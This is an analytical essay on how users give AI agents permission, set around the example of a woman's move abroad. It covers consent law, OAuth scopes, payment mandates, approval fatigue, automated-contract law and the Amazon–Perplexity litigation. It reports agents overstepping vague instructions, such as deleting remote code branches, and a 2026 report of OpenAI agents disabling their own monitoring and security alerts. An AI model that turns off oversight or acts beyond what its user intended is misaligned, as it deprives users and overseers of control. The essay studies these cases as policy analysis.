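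### Dividing the work of foresight

The uniform Act spares a principal much of the work of foreseeing and forbidding unwelcome acts. She describes a wide class of acts in a few words. Drawing on other people's experience, the legislature withholds a few dangerous types of act unless she names them. Duties that she cannot waive govern everything else, including acts that neither she nor the legislature foresaw.

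This method works only if the dangerous acts are few and fairly easy to recognise. A gift is usually easy to distinguish from a sale, though selling a house to a friend for a tenth of its value is close to a gift. Someone also has to keep the list up to date. The 2006 Act treats reading the principal's email as an incidental power, but the Vermont Legislature's *Sample POA Form* (2022) includes access to the content of electronic communications among the acts she must initial separately.

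A standard list can include only what would worry most people. Ana may care far more about her piano than about a change to her life insurance, yet her brother could sell the piano under his general authority. If he knew she expected to keep it, selling it would breach his duty to follow her expectations. If he did not know, he could sell it whenever he honestly and reasonably judged that to be in her best interest. To prevent that, she would need to tell him or write the exception into the document.

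## How do people give AI agents permission today, and does it work?

Ana's brother would act under a signed document and a statute that fills many of its gaps. Her AI agent has one sentence of instructions, access to her email and calendar, and a spending limit. Users generally give AI agents permission either by granting access and setting limits before the work starts, or by agreeing to each step shortly before the agent takes it (per-action approval).

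### From the instruction to the result

An AI agent works in a loop. Its language model reads the instruction and anything the agent has found so far, then chooses an action, such as searching Ana's inbox for her tenancy agreement. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next one. The loop continues until the model concludes that it has finished or stops to ask a question. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday by browsing for recommendations, searching for flights and messaging an airline through a chat service.

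Each action depends on earlier results, so nobody, not even the agent, can list the steps beforehand. Suppose a van firm replies that it has nothing free in the last week of May. Ana's agent could try another firm, ask about another week or look into sending her furniture by sea, and each option leads to further choices. Biobanks also can't foresee every study they will be asked to support, but they can take weeks to consider a new one, whereas an AI agent may reach its next decision in seconds.

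AI agents can also complete much longer tasks than they could until recently. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

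These figures come mostly from software tasks whose results METR can check, and they don't show how many steps a model takes. Even so, 27 hours is more than three working days, and someone who delegated that much work to a colleague would not expect to hear about every decision.

Moving house also involves choices that have no correct answer to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are only indirect evidence about whether an agent could tell that Ana would miss her piano, and models are improving on such tasks too. But they suggest an agent may carry out a long task competently and still misjudge what its user would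 want.

### Access scopes

AI agents often get access to their users' accounts through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one online service use data from another without the user's password. South and colleagues describe an online calendar that needs a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller signs in to the airline's website and agrees to the request. The airline then gives the calendar service a token, a digital pass it can use to fetch the itinerary. The token carries one or more scopes, labels for what its holder may do, such as "read bookings". The token keeps working while the traveller is offline, which also suits an agent that works overnight.

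An access scope determines only what the software will let the agent do, so it can differ from the scope of consent. Ana's agent can hardly organise a move without sending email, so she gives it an access scope for that. The software will then let it send any email, including one that offers her piano to a charity.

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) calls access scopes "discrete, static, and binary", because each one either allows a kind of request or does not. For example, a scope can let one AI agent use another's data analysis service, but it cannot specify whether the first agent may keep the results after the session, combine them with other people's or pass them to a third agent. It also cannot require the agent to tell its user before making an expensive request.

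### Signed credentials

South and colleagues propose adding a set of linked digital credentials to OAuth. One identifies the user, and another identifies the AI agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs a "delegation token" that authorises the agent to act for them. The token can include a summary of the task, its limits, an expiry date and a way to revoke it. A shop or bank could check these credentials before dealing with the agent, much as a bank clerk reads a power of attorney.

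Describing an agent's limitations can matter as much as describing its powers. In one example, a doctor's AI agent logs in to a medical website with the doctor's ordinary account, so the website treats the agent as able to do whatever a doctor can. But the agent cannot process video, so it suggests a diagnosis without using a specialist's recorded assessment. If the login had indicated this limitation, the website could have asked a person to watch the recording.

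South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and accounts, from limits on tasks. Resources are fairly easy to list, and a computer can reliably enforce a rule that an agent may read a folder but not change it. An open-ended task is much harder to describe as a set of permitted operations. They therefore suggest that users state their limits in ordinary language, have a language model translate them into exact rules about resources, and then check the translation. For example, a user might allow an agent to work on everything about "projectAlpha" except the financial folders, and the model would turn this into a list of folders. The user may miss a mistake in a long list, and the list can go out of date as new folders appear.

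Dividing up access can also roughly substitute for stating a purpose. If a user gives an agent separate credentials for work and home, it cannot use her work documents to fill in a personal form. This would protect Ana's medical records if she kept them in a separate account, but not if they were in the inbox the agent needs for the move.

### Payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for secure sign-in. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines mandates, which are signed digital statements that authorise an agent to buy something and pay for it. If the user is present, she sees the finished order and approves it. If she will be absent, she approves constraints, and the agent later puts together an order and signs it with its own digital key. The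 merchant must check that the order meets every constraint, and the company that supplies the payment details must do the same for the payment.

*Agents of Commerce* describes a buyer who wants a particular model of running shoe as soon as it goes on sale. The agent asks her to set terms such as a top price, a size and a colour, and can then buy the shoes while she is asleep. If she had approved the finished order, she would have given specific consent. Approving the terms is more like Manson's order for five red apples. She doesn't know which shop the shoes will come from or exactly what they will cost, but shoes in the wrong size would not fill the order.

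AP2 also limits what one approval can cover. It recommends that the constraints expire as soon as the task allows, and it bars the agent from using them for several different orders. The approval screen must run on ordinary code, not a language model, so the user sees the terms themselves instead of the agent's description of them. The signed records can serve as evidence in a dispute.

But the agent drafts those terms, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants. If the agent has misunderstood her, she may sign terms that reflect its mistake. Each type of constraint also needs a procedure that a computer can use to decide whether an order meets it. Such a procedure exists for a maximum price but not for "a flat I would be happy in".

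### What these limits leave out

The table shows how Ana's email access and her £4,000 limit apply to the six things her agent did, assuming the agent arranged everything by email.

| Act | Does her email access allow it? | Does the £4,000 limit allow it? | What neither takes into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a van for £1,900 | Yes | Yes | Whether the firm is careful with furniture |
| Ending her broadband contract for £120 | Yes | Yes | Whether she needs the connection until she leaves |
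| Giving her piano to a charity | Yes | Yes, since she pays nothing | Whether she wants to keep it |
| Signing a twelve-month lease at €1,100 a month | Yes | Yes, for the first month's rent | The other eleven months |
| Sending her medical records to a clinic | Yes | Yes, since she pays nothing | Whether the clinic needs all of them |
| Handing part of the job to another AI agent | Yes | Yes, if any fee is small enough | What the other agent will do |

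Neither limit would have stopped any of the six. The van and the broadband fee come to £2,020, which leaves more than enough for a month's rent. A spending limit restricts what Ana pays now but doesn't restrict what she agrees to pay later. A better rule could multiply the rent by the length of the lease, but whoever wrote it would have to think of leases first, and it wouldn't cover the next long commitment if that were a phone contract or a school place.

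Purpose is harder to build into a grant. Ana gave the agent access to her inbox so that it could organise a move, but the software doesn't check whether the agent is reading a message for that reason. *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal model of consent that includes a purpose. It represents each consent as five items: who gives it, who receives it, the rules they agree on, the receiver's stated goal and the action that needs consent. A change in the agent, action, goal or rules requires new consent.

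Apeiron and colleagues define an action by its effect and the resource it uses or affects. Moving Ana's piano and giving it away would both clear the flat, but under this definition they would be different actions, so consent to the first would not cover the second. This describes what Ana permitted more accurately than any access scope does. She could also authorise several actions at once, but only those that she or the agent had already thought of.

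No rule of this sort can ensure that an agent is tactful. Suppose the agent tells Ana's landlord that she is leaving because of the damp, when she was hoping he would give her a good reference. The agent was allowed to write to him, and the message helped with the move. Its mistake was in how it did something it was permitted to do, like that of the spokesperson who announced a company's policy in derogatory language.

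### Vague instructions

Users can convey purpose and tact through instructions in ordinary language, but the agent has to interpret them. Phrases like "sensitive data" mean different things in different contexts, so South and colleagues recommend using such instructions as guidance, alongside strict limits on resources.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's records. Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for writing software. One user asked it to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent started deleting branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent chose the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

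ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two more serious cases, from October 2026, in which agents misread routine instructions. One agent took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to turn off alerts to OpenAI's security team. Another was moving a program and removed its monitoring so that the program would match a reference version.

In each of these cases, the user's words could be read broadly enough to cover what the agent did. Under the evidential account of consent, that isn't enough, because the available evidence must indicate that the user intended to permit the act. An instruction not to send messages during a search is very weak evidence that anyone wanted security alerts turned off. The instruction to clean up branches is a closer case, since the user might well have meant the remote ones, and the agent could have asked.

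### Taking permission back

Ana can cancel her agent's token, and services that check it will then refuse further requests. But cancelling it does not recover information the agent has already given out. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, their report on a workshop of thirty experts. An agent gives a user's address to a restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another. The first restaurant now has the address, although the user got nothing in return and might have preferred the second restaurant anyway.

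Withdrawing consent becomes harder once an agent has passed work to other agents. Suppose Ana's job in Lisbon falls through and she calls off the move. Her own agent stops, but the second agent it gave part of the work to may not be notified. That agent may keep making bookings as if she still consented, and the firms it has contacted may already have a list of her belongings. Under agency law, a human agent also keeps his authority until he has notice that the principal has revoked it, but the principal normally knows whom to tell, while Ana may not know that the second AI agent exists.

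It can also be unclear what permission the principal would be withdrawing. Apeiron (2025), in *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, imagines someone who lets an AI agent send meeting invitations and pass that permission to other agents. One of those agents then invites a person she does not want there. Apeiron asks whether she has given up her right to decide who attends. If she permitted each agent to invite only people she would welcome, the invitation was unauthorised. If she left the choice of guests to the agents, she can change the arrangement for the next meeting but has less ground to complain about this one.

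South and colleagues suggest that an agent delegating work to another should also pass on its own limits. The receiving agent would reply with its interpretation of those limits, for example that it may read only two columns of a set of transactions, and the user or the first agent would approve that interpretation. This could keep the second agent within the original limits, but it does not guarantee that the second agent will be told if permission is later withdrawn. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents.

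An expiry date partly avoids the problem, because nobody has to tell the agents that the permission has ended. If a permission ends on Friday, it ends for every agent that relies on it, provided each agent receives the date along with the permission. But a short expiry means the user must keep renewing her consent, which adds to the requests she has to answer.

When an AI agent uses another agent's service, it accepts that service's terms on its user's behalf, and those terms can also change. Kadaboina points out that two widely used protocols for connecting agents have no mechanism for notifying the agent of changes. Ana's agent could therefore keep using a service under terms that neither she nor the agent has seen. Whether those terms legally bind her is a separate question.

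### Approving each step

Per-action approval seems to avoid many of these difficulties. The user doesn't have to predict anything, because she sees each step when the agent proposes it, as if she had set a dynamic consent platform to ask about everything. She can also refuse one step without cancelling the whole task. However, South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users start approving frequent requests without proper review.

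The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, which used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic had previously reported a 93% approval rate for prompts.

If 97 commands in every 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 of them, so the 97% figure is not by itself evidence that users are careless. The contrast with plans may mean that users read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they lose little by rejecting it before any work has started.

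Users' settings are clearer evidence that many people do not want to decide on each action. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules covered almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether, so many users were giving something close to blanket consent.

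Anthropic also ran an experiment. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it. (No dangerous command ever ran.)

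Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts.

The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Shorter sessions would therefore not solve the problem. The decline may also have occurred because testers who approved prompts without reading them worked faster and were more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position.

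It is unclear how well the result applies to ordinary users. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than people working on their own computers, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The test also used coding commands, so it is weak evidence of how Ana would respond to the question "Give your piano to this charity?"

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these figures to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automated check as the default on most of its plans. It reported that the check stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. The company benefits if its agents can work longer without interruption, so it had a reason to look for evidence against prompts. Still, 13.6% is so far below what careful review would achieve that prompts could be a reliable safeguard only if the testers' performance was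 very unrepresentative.

Evidence from outside Anthropic supports the same conclusion, but less directly. Kadaboina built a system for a consumer technology company that blocked users until they accepted the latest terms of service. Half of them spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The system could prove which version each person had accepted, but not that anyone had understood it. Jenkins and colleagues, drawing on expert opinion from a workshop, expect requests for consent at every decision to fail as cookie banners have, because people got used to the banners and stopped making informed choices. Neither source measured how people supervise an AI agent, but both make it less likely that Anthropic's result is specific to its own product or testers.

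### What does a click permit?

If a user approves a dangerous command by reflex, she may not have consented to it. On the mental account, that depends on whether she meant to permit the command, and she may have meant only to dismiss the prompt. On the evidential account, a click is normally good evidence that she intends to permit the act on the screen. But a company that knows users rarely refuse dangerous commands has reason to doubt a click approving one. Approval of a dangerous command is therefore much weaker evidence of consent than approval of a harmless one, which most users would knowingly allow.

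One could reply, following Bolinger, that a click publicly communicates permission and that users must accept responsibility for it. But Bolinger requires that people can generally avoid sending such a signal without undue burden. Reading one prompt is no great burden, but if Ana's agent asked her 200 times and she spent thirty seconds on each prompt, answering them would take an hour and forty minutes, with interruptions throughout. She might accept that for a move abroad, but someone whose agent asks hundreds of questions every day could fairly say that no one can read them all.

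Ana must also understand what she is approving. A prompt that shows her a plainly worded email offering the piano to a charity gives her and the agent a shared understanding of the action, but a line of code doesn't if she can't read code. Even when each prompt is clear, she may not see where a series of steps is leading. The agent might ask to photograph the piano, then to look up local charities, then to find out which ones collect. Each request is harmless, and by the time the agent asks to confirm a collection on Thursday, she may be approving out of habit. A plan that included "give away furniture that will not fit" would have shown her the whole decision.

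An automated check may protect users from dangerous commands better than clicking to approve each one does. But when the check lets a command through, the users have not consented to that specific command. Their permission has to come from what they said at the start, just as donors' permission does when an ethics committee approves a study under broad consent.

### Choosing when to ask

Many of these problems would shrink if agents asked less often and at the right moments. South and colleagues suggest fixed rules for common cases and a request for approval when the rules neither allow nor forbid an action. Jenkins and colleagues mention agents that learn what a user wants and ask only when they depart from the expected course. For very sensitive decisions, they suggest requiring the user to prove her identity instead of just clicking "yes", which would also make reflexive approval less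 likely.

Both groups acknowledge that the threshold is hard to set. If it is too low, the prompts return, and if it is too high, the agent takes a serious step without asking. Ana would want the agent to ask about the piano but not about the colour of the van, although she mentioned neither. To tell them apart, the agent has to judge what matters to her, and an agent that treats the piano as just another heavy object will not ask.

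## Is a user bound when an AI agent does something unforeseen?

Suppose Ana's AI agent signs a twelve-month lease overnight and she finds out the next morning. Whether she consented depends on what her instruction conveyed. The lease may bind her even if she did not consent, because the landlord has relied on the signature and may have turned other tenants away. The law already lets human agents with apparent authority bind principals who did not consent.

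The difference affects whom Ana can complain to. If she consented to the lease, she has no complaint about the signing, even if she dislikes the flat. If the lease binds her without her consent, she owes the landlord rent but may have a claim against the company that supplied the agent. If the lease does not bind her, the landlord has to find another tenant.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The main American rule is older than today's AI agents. The commission that later drafted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act also produced the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person's review. Section 14, which Minnesota Revisor of Statutes'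 *Automated Transactions* gives in full, has three rules:

1. Two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the resulting terms.
2. An electronic agent and an individual can also form a contract, for example when the individual freely does something that she knows, or has reason to know, will make the agent complete the deal.
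3. The ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms.

Ana therefore cannot escape the lease just by showing that she never read it. But § 14 only makes such contracts possible. It does not settle whether a particular exchange of messages created one, or who bears the loss from a mistake.

Under § 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' comment gives the example of a computer programmed to order goods when stock information falls within certain parameters. That example is easy to apply to a shop that reorders paper when it has fewer than ten boxes. It is harder to apply to an agent that decides for itself that moving house requires a lease, because there are no such parameters to check the decision against.

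Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes, but probably not one made by their own agent. Suppose Ana types 100 boxes instead of 10 on a removal firm's automated website, and the site gives her no chance to correct the error. She can cancel the order if she tells the firm promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the boxes and has not benefited from them. The rule covers an error that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If Ana's own agent orders 100 boxes, the error is not hers in that sense, and she has to rely on the general law of mistake.

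The drafters thought programs might one day learn from experience and write themselves new instructions. They left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" to cover such programs, but their general principle was that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results, because the tool has no will of its own.

### Whose act it is, and who may rely on it

The UN's commission on international trade law adopted a more detailed text in 2024, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide. It has legal force only where a state enacts it. Article 7 governs attribution, which means linking a system's action to a person:

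1. Between the parties to a contract, any procedure they have agreed on decides whose action it is.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. An unexpected outcome is not enough by itself to prevent attribution.
4. Other law determines the legal consequences of attribution.

Under the guide, who counts as the user depends on who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, the nature of the contract and the customs of the trade. The user need not know about the individual steps, and her actual state of mind is irrelevant. The lease would almost certainly be Ana's act, since she set the agent to work and would live in the flat. This is less clear if a second AI agent signed the lease, because another company may have deployed and controlled that agent.

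Article 7 deliberately does not ask whether Ana consented. Her expectations matter only under Article 8, which states may leave out. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 8 prevents the other party from relying on an action if, in all the circumstances, both of these conditions hold:

- the party to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she did not expect it.

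The table applies this test to three leases that Ana's agent might have signed, assuming that the law governing them includes Article 8.

| Lease | Could Ana reasonably have expected it? | Should the landlord have known that she did not expect it? | May he rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months at €1,100 a month | Probably, since people who move abroad need somewhere to live | No | Yes |
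| Five years at €1,100 a month, his usual term | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Twelve months at €11,000 a month, for a flat he advertised at €1,100 | No | Yes | No |

The five-year lease shows that a user can be bound without consenting. Ana did not intend the lease, and her instruction is poor evidence that she did, but the landlord may still hold her to it because he had no warning that it would surprise her. Article 8 protects her only against someone who takes advantage of her surprise when he knew about it or should have noticed it.

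The Model Law covers only contracts, so it would not determine whether Ana can recover the piano she gave away or what follows from sending her medical records to the clinic.

### Protecting consumers before and after the agent acts

In 2025, the European Law Institute (ELI), an association of lawyers that drafts model rules, adopted a set of them for digital assistants in consumer contracts. These rules differ from the Model Law in two main ways.

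Article 6 lets the consumer confirm, object or opt out before the contract binds her. Confirmation resembles per-action approval and is similarly weak when people click without reading. Objection requires less of the consumer, but her silence counts as permission, which is fair only if she hears about the proposed contract in time. A notice at 2 a.m. that a lease will go ahead at 3 a.m. would give Ana no real chance to object.

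Article 22 limits when an assistant's acts are attributed to the consumer at all. Under the Model Law, an unexpected lease is still Ana's act, and whether it binds her depends only on whether the landlord may rely on it. If Article 22 prevents the lease from being attributed to her, it cannot bind her, and the landlord's reliance is never considered.

The difference makes sense because the texts are for different people. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that someone who uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of what it does. A company that trades through software can test it and negotiate its contracts, whereas someone moving house can usually do neither. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of terms that companies could adopt, which the ELI has not yet approved.

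### Ether at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades made at a price that nobody noticed at the time. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency trading platform through a program written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. When the program had too little data to calculate a price, it offered to sell ether at a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin each, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

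In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine stopped the program that kept the market supplied with orders. The platform's software then calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough security for their loans. It automatically closed their positions by buying ether with their bitcoin, and B2C2's fallback offers were among the few left. The customers paid about 3,092.5 bitcoin for 309.25 ether, worth about 12.4 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because the platform's terms made completed trades final.

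Quoine argued that the trades should not stand because the customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew or ought to have known about. Since a program has no knowledge of its own, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority considered what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It found that he had not known, and should not have known, that anyone who accepted such a price would be doing so by mistake, and that he had not meant to take advantage of such a mistake. It also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contracts. Quoine was therefore liable for reversing the trades.

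Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. Such a trader would have seen immediately that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach suits a program whose output follows from its instructions, because someone chose the fallback price and can explain why. It would work badly if Ana's AI agent agreed with the landlord's AI agent on a rent of €11,000 a month. Nobody would have chosen that figure, the developers would never have heard of the flat, and the landlord might not have known about the deal when it was made. If a court considered only what people knew before the deal, the landlord could nearly always keep the windfall. Mance's approach would let Ana get out of the lease once the landlord read it and saw the obvious error.

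That approach has a drawback in fast markets, where a trader may already have used the proceeds of one trade to make another. Finality matters less for a lease that nobody has acted on yet.

The Model Law's drafters considered a rule that would have inferred a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation, but they left the matter to judges. Article 8 might have helped Quoine's customers, since they could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. But it does not specify when B2C2 would have needed to realise this, and any agreement between the parties overrides it, perhaps including the platform's rule that trades were final.

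### Entering a site whose owner objects

A landlord who signs a lease has at least chosen to deal with Ana, but some businesses refuse to deal with AI agents at all. Ana's permission cannot waive those businesses' rights, just as Penelope could not lend Rex's pen.

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports Amazon's complaint that Perplexity did not disclose when Comet was shopping for someone. Perplexity holds that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Amazon compares such agents to delivery and travel services, which identify themselves to the businesses they use.

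Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. A 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, seemed to help Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court let a site's owner revoke a third party's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords.

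In March 2026 a trial judge temporarily barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect and set it aside on 4 August. According to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court reasoned that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user operated it from her own computer. The user, not Perplexity, had therefore accessed Amazon's servers, and Amazon was unlikely to win under either law it relied on. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

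The court decided who was entering the site, and limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in this Act and to the facts before it. It did not decide that a user's permission overrides a site owner's refusal. The law firm Shumaker points out that the result depended on how the browser, Perplexity's servers and Amazon's servers were connected. An agent that runs entirely on its supplier's computers might be a harder case, even if the user gave it the same instruction.

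The ruling also leaves users exposed to possible claims, because a user who is considered to have entered the site herself may also have broken its rules. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He worries that people could incur serious liability by accident if they have to check the terms of every site they visit, but accepts that site owners need some power to exclude others, for example to stop hostile attacks.

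Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case has returned to the trial court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

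Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised AI agent broke conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

If those conditions are enforceable, Perplexity's argument about inherited permissions is weak. A user can pass on only the access she has, and Amazon may have given her access on condition that she does not send an AI agent. Calling the agent her tool does not remove the condition, because an owner can also restrict the tools that visitors bring. But few customers will have read the conditions. Someone who tells an agent to "buy packing boxes" may not know which shops it will visit, so she could break a contract through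 a step she never considered.

### Who should bear the loss?

One view is that the user should bear the loss when an agent makes a bad deal. She chose to use it, decided how much freedom to give it and keeps the benefit when it does well. The other party usually cannot see her instructions. If she could disown any deal that surprised her, she could keep the good ones and reject the bad ones. Suppose Ana's agent books a van for £1,900 and another firm offers one for £1,500 the next day. Under that rule, she would have every reason to say she had never expected the first booking. Removal firms would soon stop dealing with AI agents or charge them more.

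The opposing view is that the supplier should pay, because it designed the agent and can foresee more of its mistakes. Ana has seen the agent organise one move, while the supplier may have records of thousands. The supplier can test for a recurring fault and correct it for everyone, and it can also spread the cost. If one move in 10,000 ends with a mistaken commitment that costs £10,000, an extra £1 per move would cover the losses, which would otherwise fall entirely on one user. UNCITRAL acknowledges that people increasingly use systems they have little control over, and that they may not understand any information they receive about how a system works.

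But the supplier does not know everything that matters. It cannot discover that Ana loves her piano if nothing in her messages suggests it. If it had to pay for every unwelcome step its agents take, it might make them ask about everything, and many users would approve the requests without reading them. Careful users would also pay higher prices to cover losses caused by other people's vague instructions.

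These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different relationships. The argument about reliance supports holding Ana to the lease when the landlord had no warning, but it doesn't support making her bear the final cost if the agent signed because of a fault that its supplier should have found. The Model Law allows both results, since it attributes the lease to her without affecting any claim she has against the supplier. Similarly, in *Quoine*, B2C2's contracts stood, and the loss fell on the platform operator whose oversight had led to the trades.

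A reasonable division of liability would depend on who could have prevented the mistake. Ana should bear the loss if she failed to state a preference she could easily have stated, and the supplier should bear it if the agent misplaced a decimal point or ignored a limit she had set. Many cases would fall between these. An agent that signs a twelve-month lease when a three-month one was available may have judged badly, but Ana could also have told it how long she wanted to stay.

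A user with a good claim against the supplier may still have trouble getting compensation. The supplier's terms may limit what it owes her, unless consumer law prevents that. She would also have to show why the agent signed, and the supplier may hold the records that could show this. The Model Law does not require anyone to disclose them, though other laws may.

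## Which parts of these models could carry over to AI agents?

Rules about who pays for a bad lease apply only after an agent has signed it, so they give the agent little help in deciding whether to sign. Surgeons, biobanks and people who hold powers of attorney have rules for deciding whether to act, but each set of rules was developed for particular circumstances, such as an unconscious patient or a committee independent of the researchers. Whether a model could carry over to AI agents depends on whether their situation shares the feature that makes the model legitimate where people use it now.

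### Surgery and the user who is awake

A surgeon's freedom to treat something he has not discussed depends on a bounded purpose, professional standards and a patient who cannot answer.

The purpose carries over fairly well if the task has a clear end. "Organise my move" is much wider than "remove my appendix", but it still excludes selling Ana's shares. It also excludes any step that would defeat an aim the agent knows she has, as Rogers's operation did.

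Professional standards carry over badly. Parrott could call other surgeons to testify that they too would have punctured the cysts, but there is no settled practice for AI agents that organise house moves. Courts could borrow the Restatement's rule that an agent must act with the care and competence normal among agents in similar circumstances, with more expected of those with special skills. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that an AI agent built for one field would then face a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same job. Well-funded companies might therefore avoid building specialised agents and leave them to firms with less money to make them safe.

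A surgeon may act without consent in an emergency because the patient cannot answer, but an AI agent can usually ask its principal. If Ana's agent finds a flat at 2 a.m., it can wait until breakfast to ask her about it, so working fast does not justify acting without her consent. Sometimes there will be a real emergency. If the removal firm cancels the night before the move while Ana is on a long flight, the agent could follow the surgical rule by booking a replacement that she can cancel and telling her when she lands. The Restatement has a similar exception for sub-agents, people whom an agent appoints to do part of the work. As Kolt explains, a human agent may normally appoint one only if he reasonably believes that the principal consents, but he may also do so in an emergency if he cannot reach her and must act to protect her interests.

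The conversation before an operation is the most useful thing to borrow from medicine. A supplier whose agents have organised thousands of moves knows that furniture often does not fit and that many landlords want a long lease, so its agent could ask Ana about both at the start.

### Research data and the independent committee

Broad consent is legitimate partly because someone other than the researcher checks whether a new study fits the terms of the consent. An automated check that the supplier runs on its own agent may block many dangerous commands, but it is not independent, because the supplier writes the check's rules and gains when tasks finish without interruption.

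An outside body would be more independent, but it could not review every act, because an agent can make as many decisions in a morning as a committee that considers a few hundred studies makes in a year. The body could instead approve standard limits for a type of task and inspect a sample of the records afterwards. Kolt describes tools that would help, including identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, logs of what it did, and access for outside auditors to the underlying models. Other AI agents could monitor at the necessary speed, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. Kolt adds that such monitoring may lead people to rely more heavily on AI agents, so a failure would do more damage.

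The right to withdraw protects a user less than it protects a donor. A donor who leaves a biobank cannot undo finished studies, but most of them do her no harm. Ana could lose a piano or a year's rent because of something her agent has already done. An annual report may be enough for biobank donors, but Ana needs to hear about an irreversible step before her agent takes it.

The case for asking only once is also weaker for AI agents. UK Biobank would have to contact half a million people about each project, but Ana's agent only has to contact Ana. Her attention is limited, so the agent cannot ask about everything, but it can ask her a few good questions.

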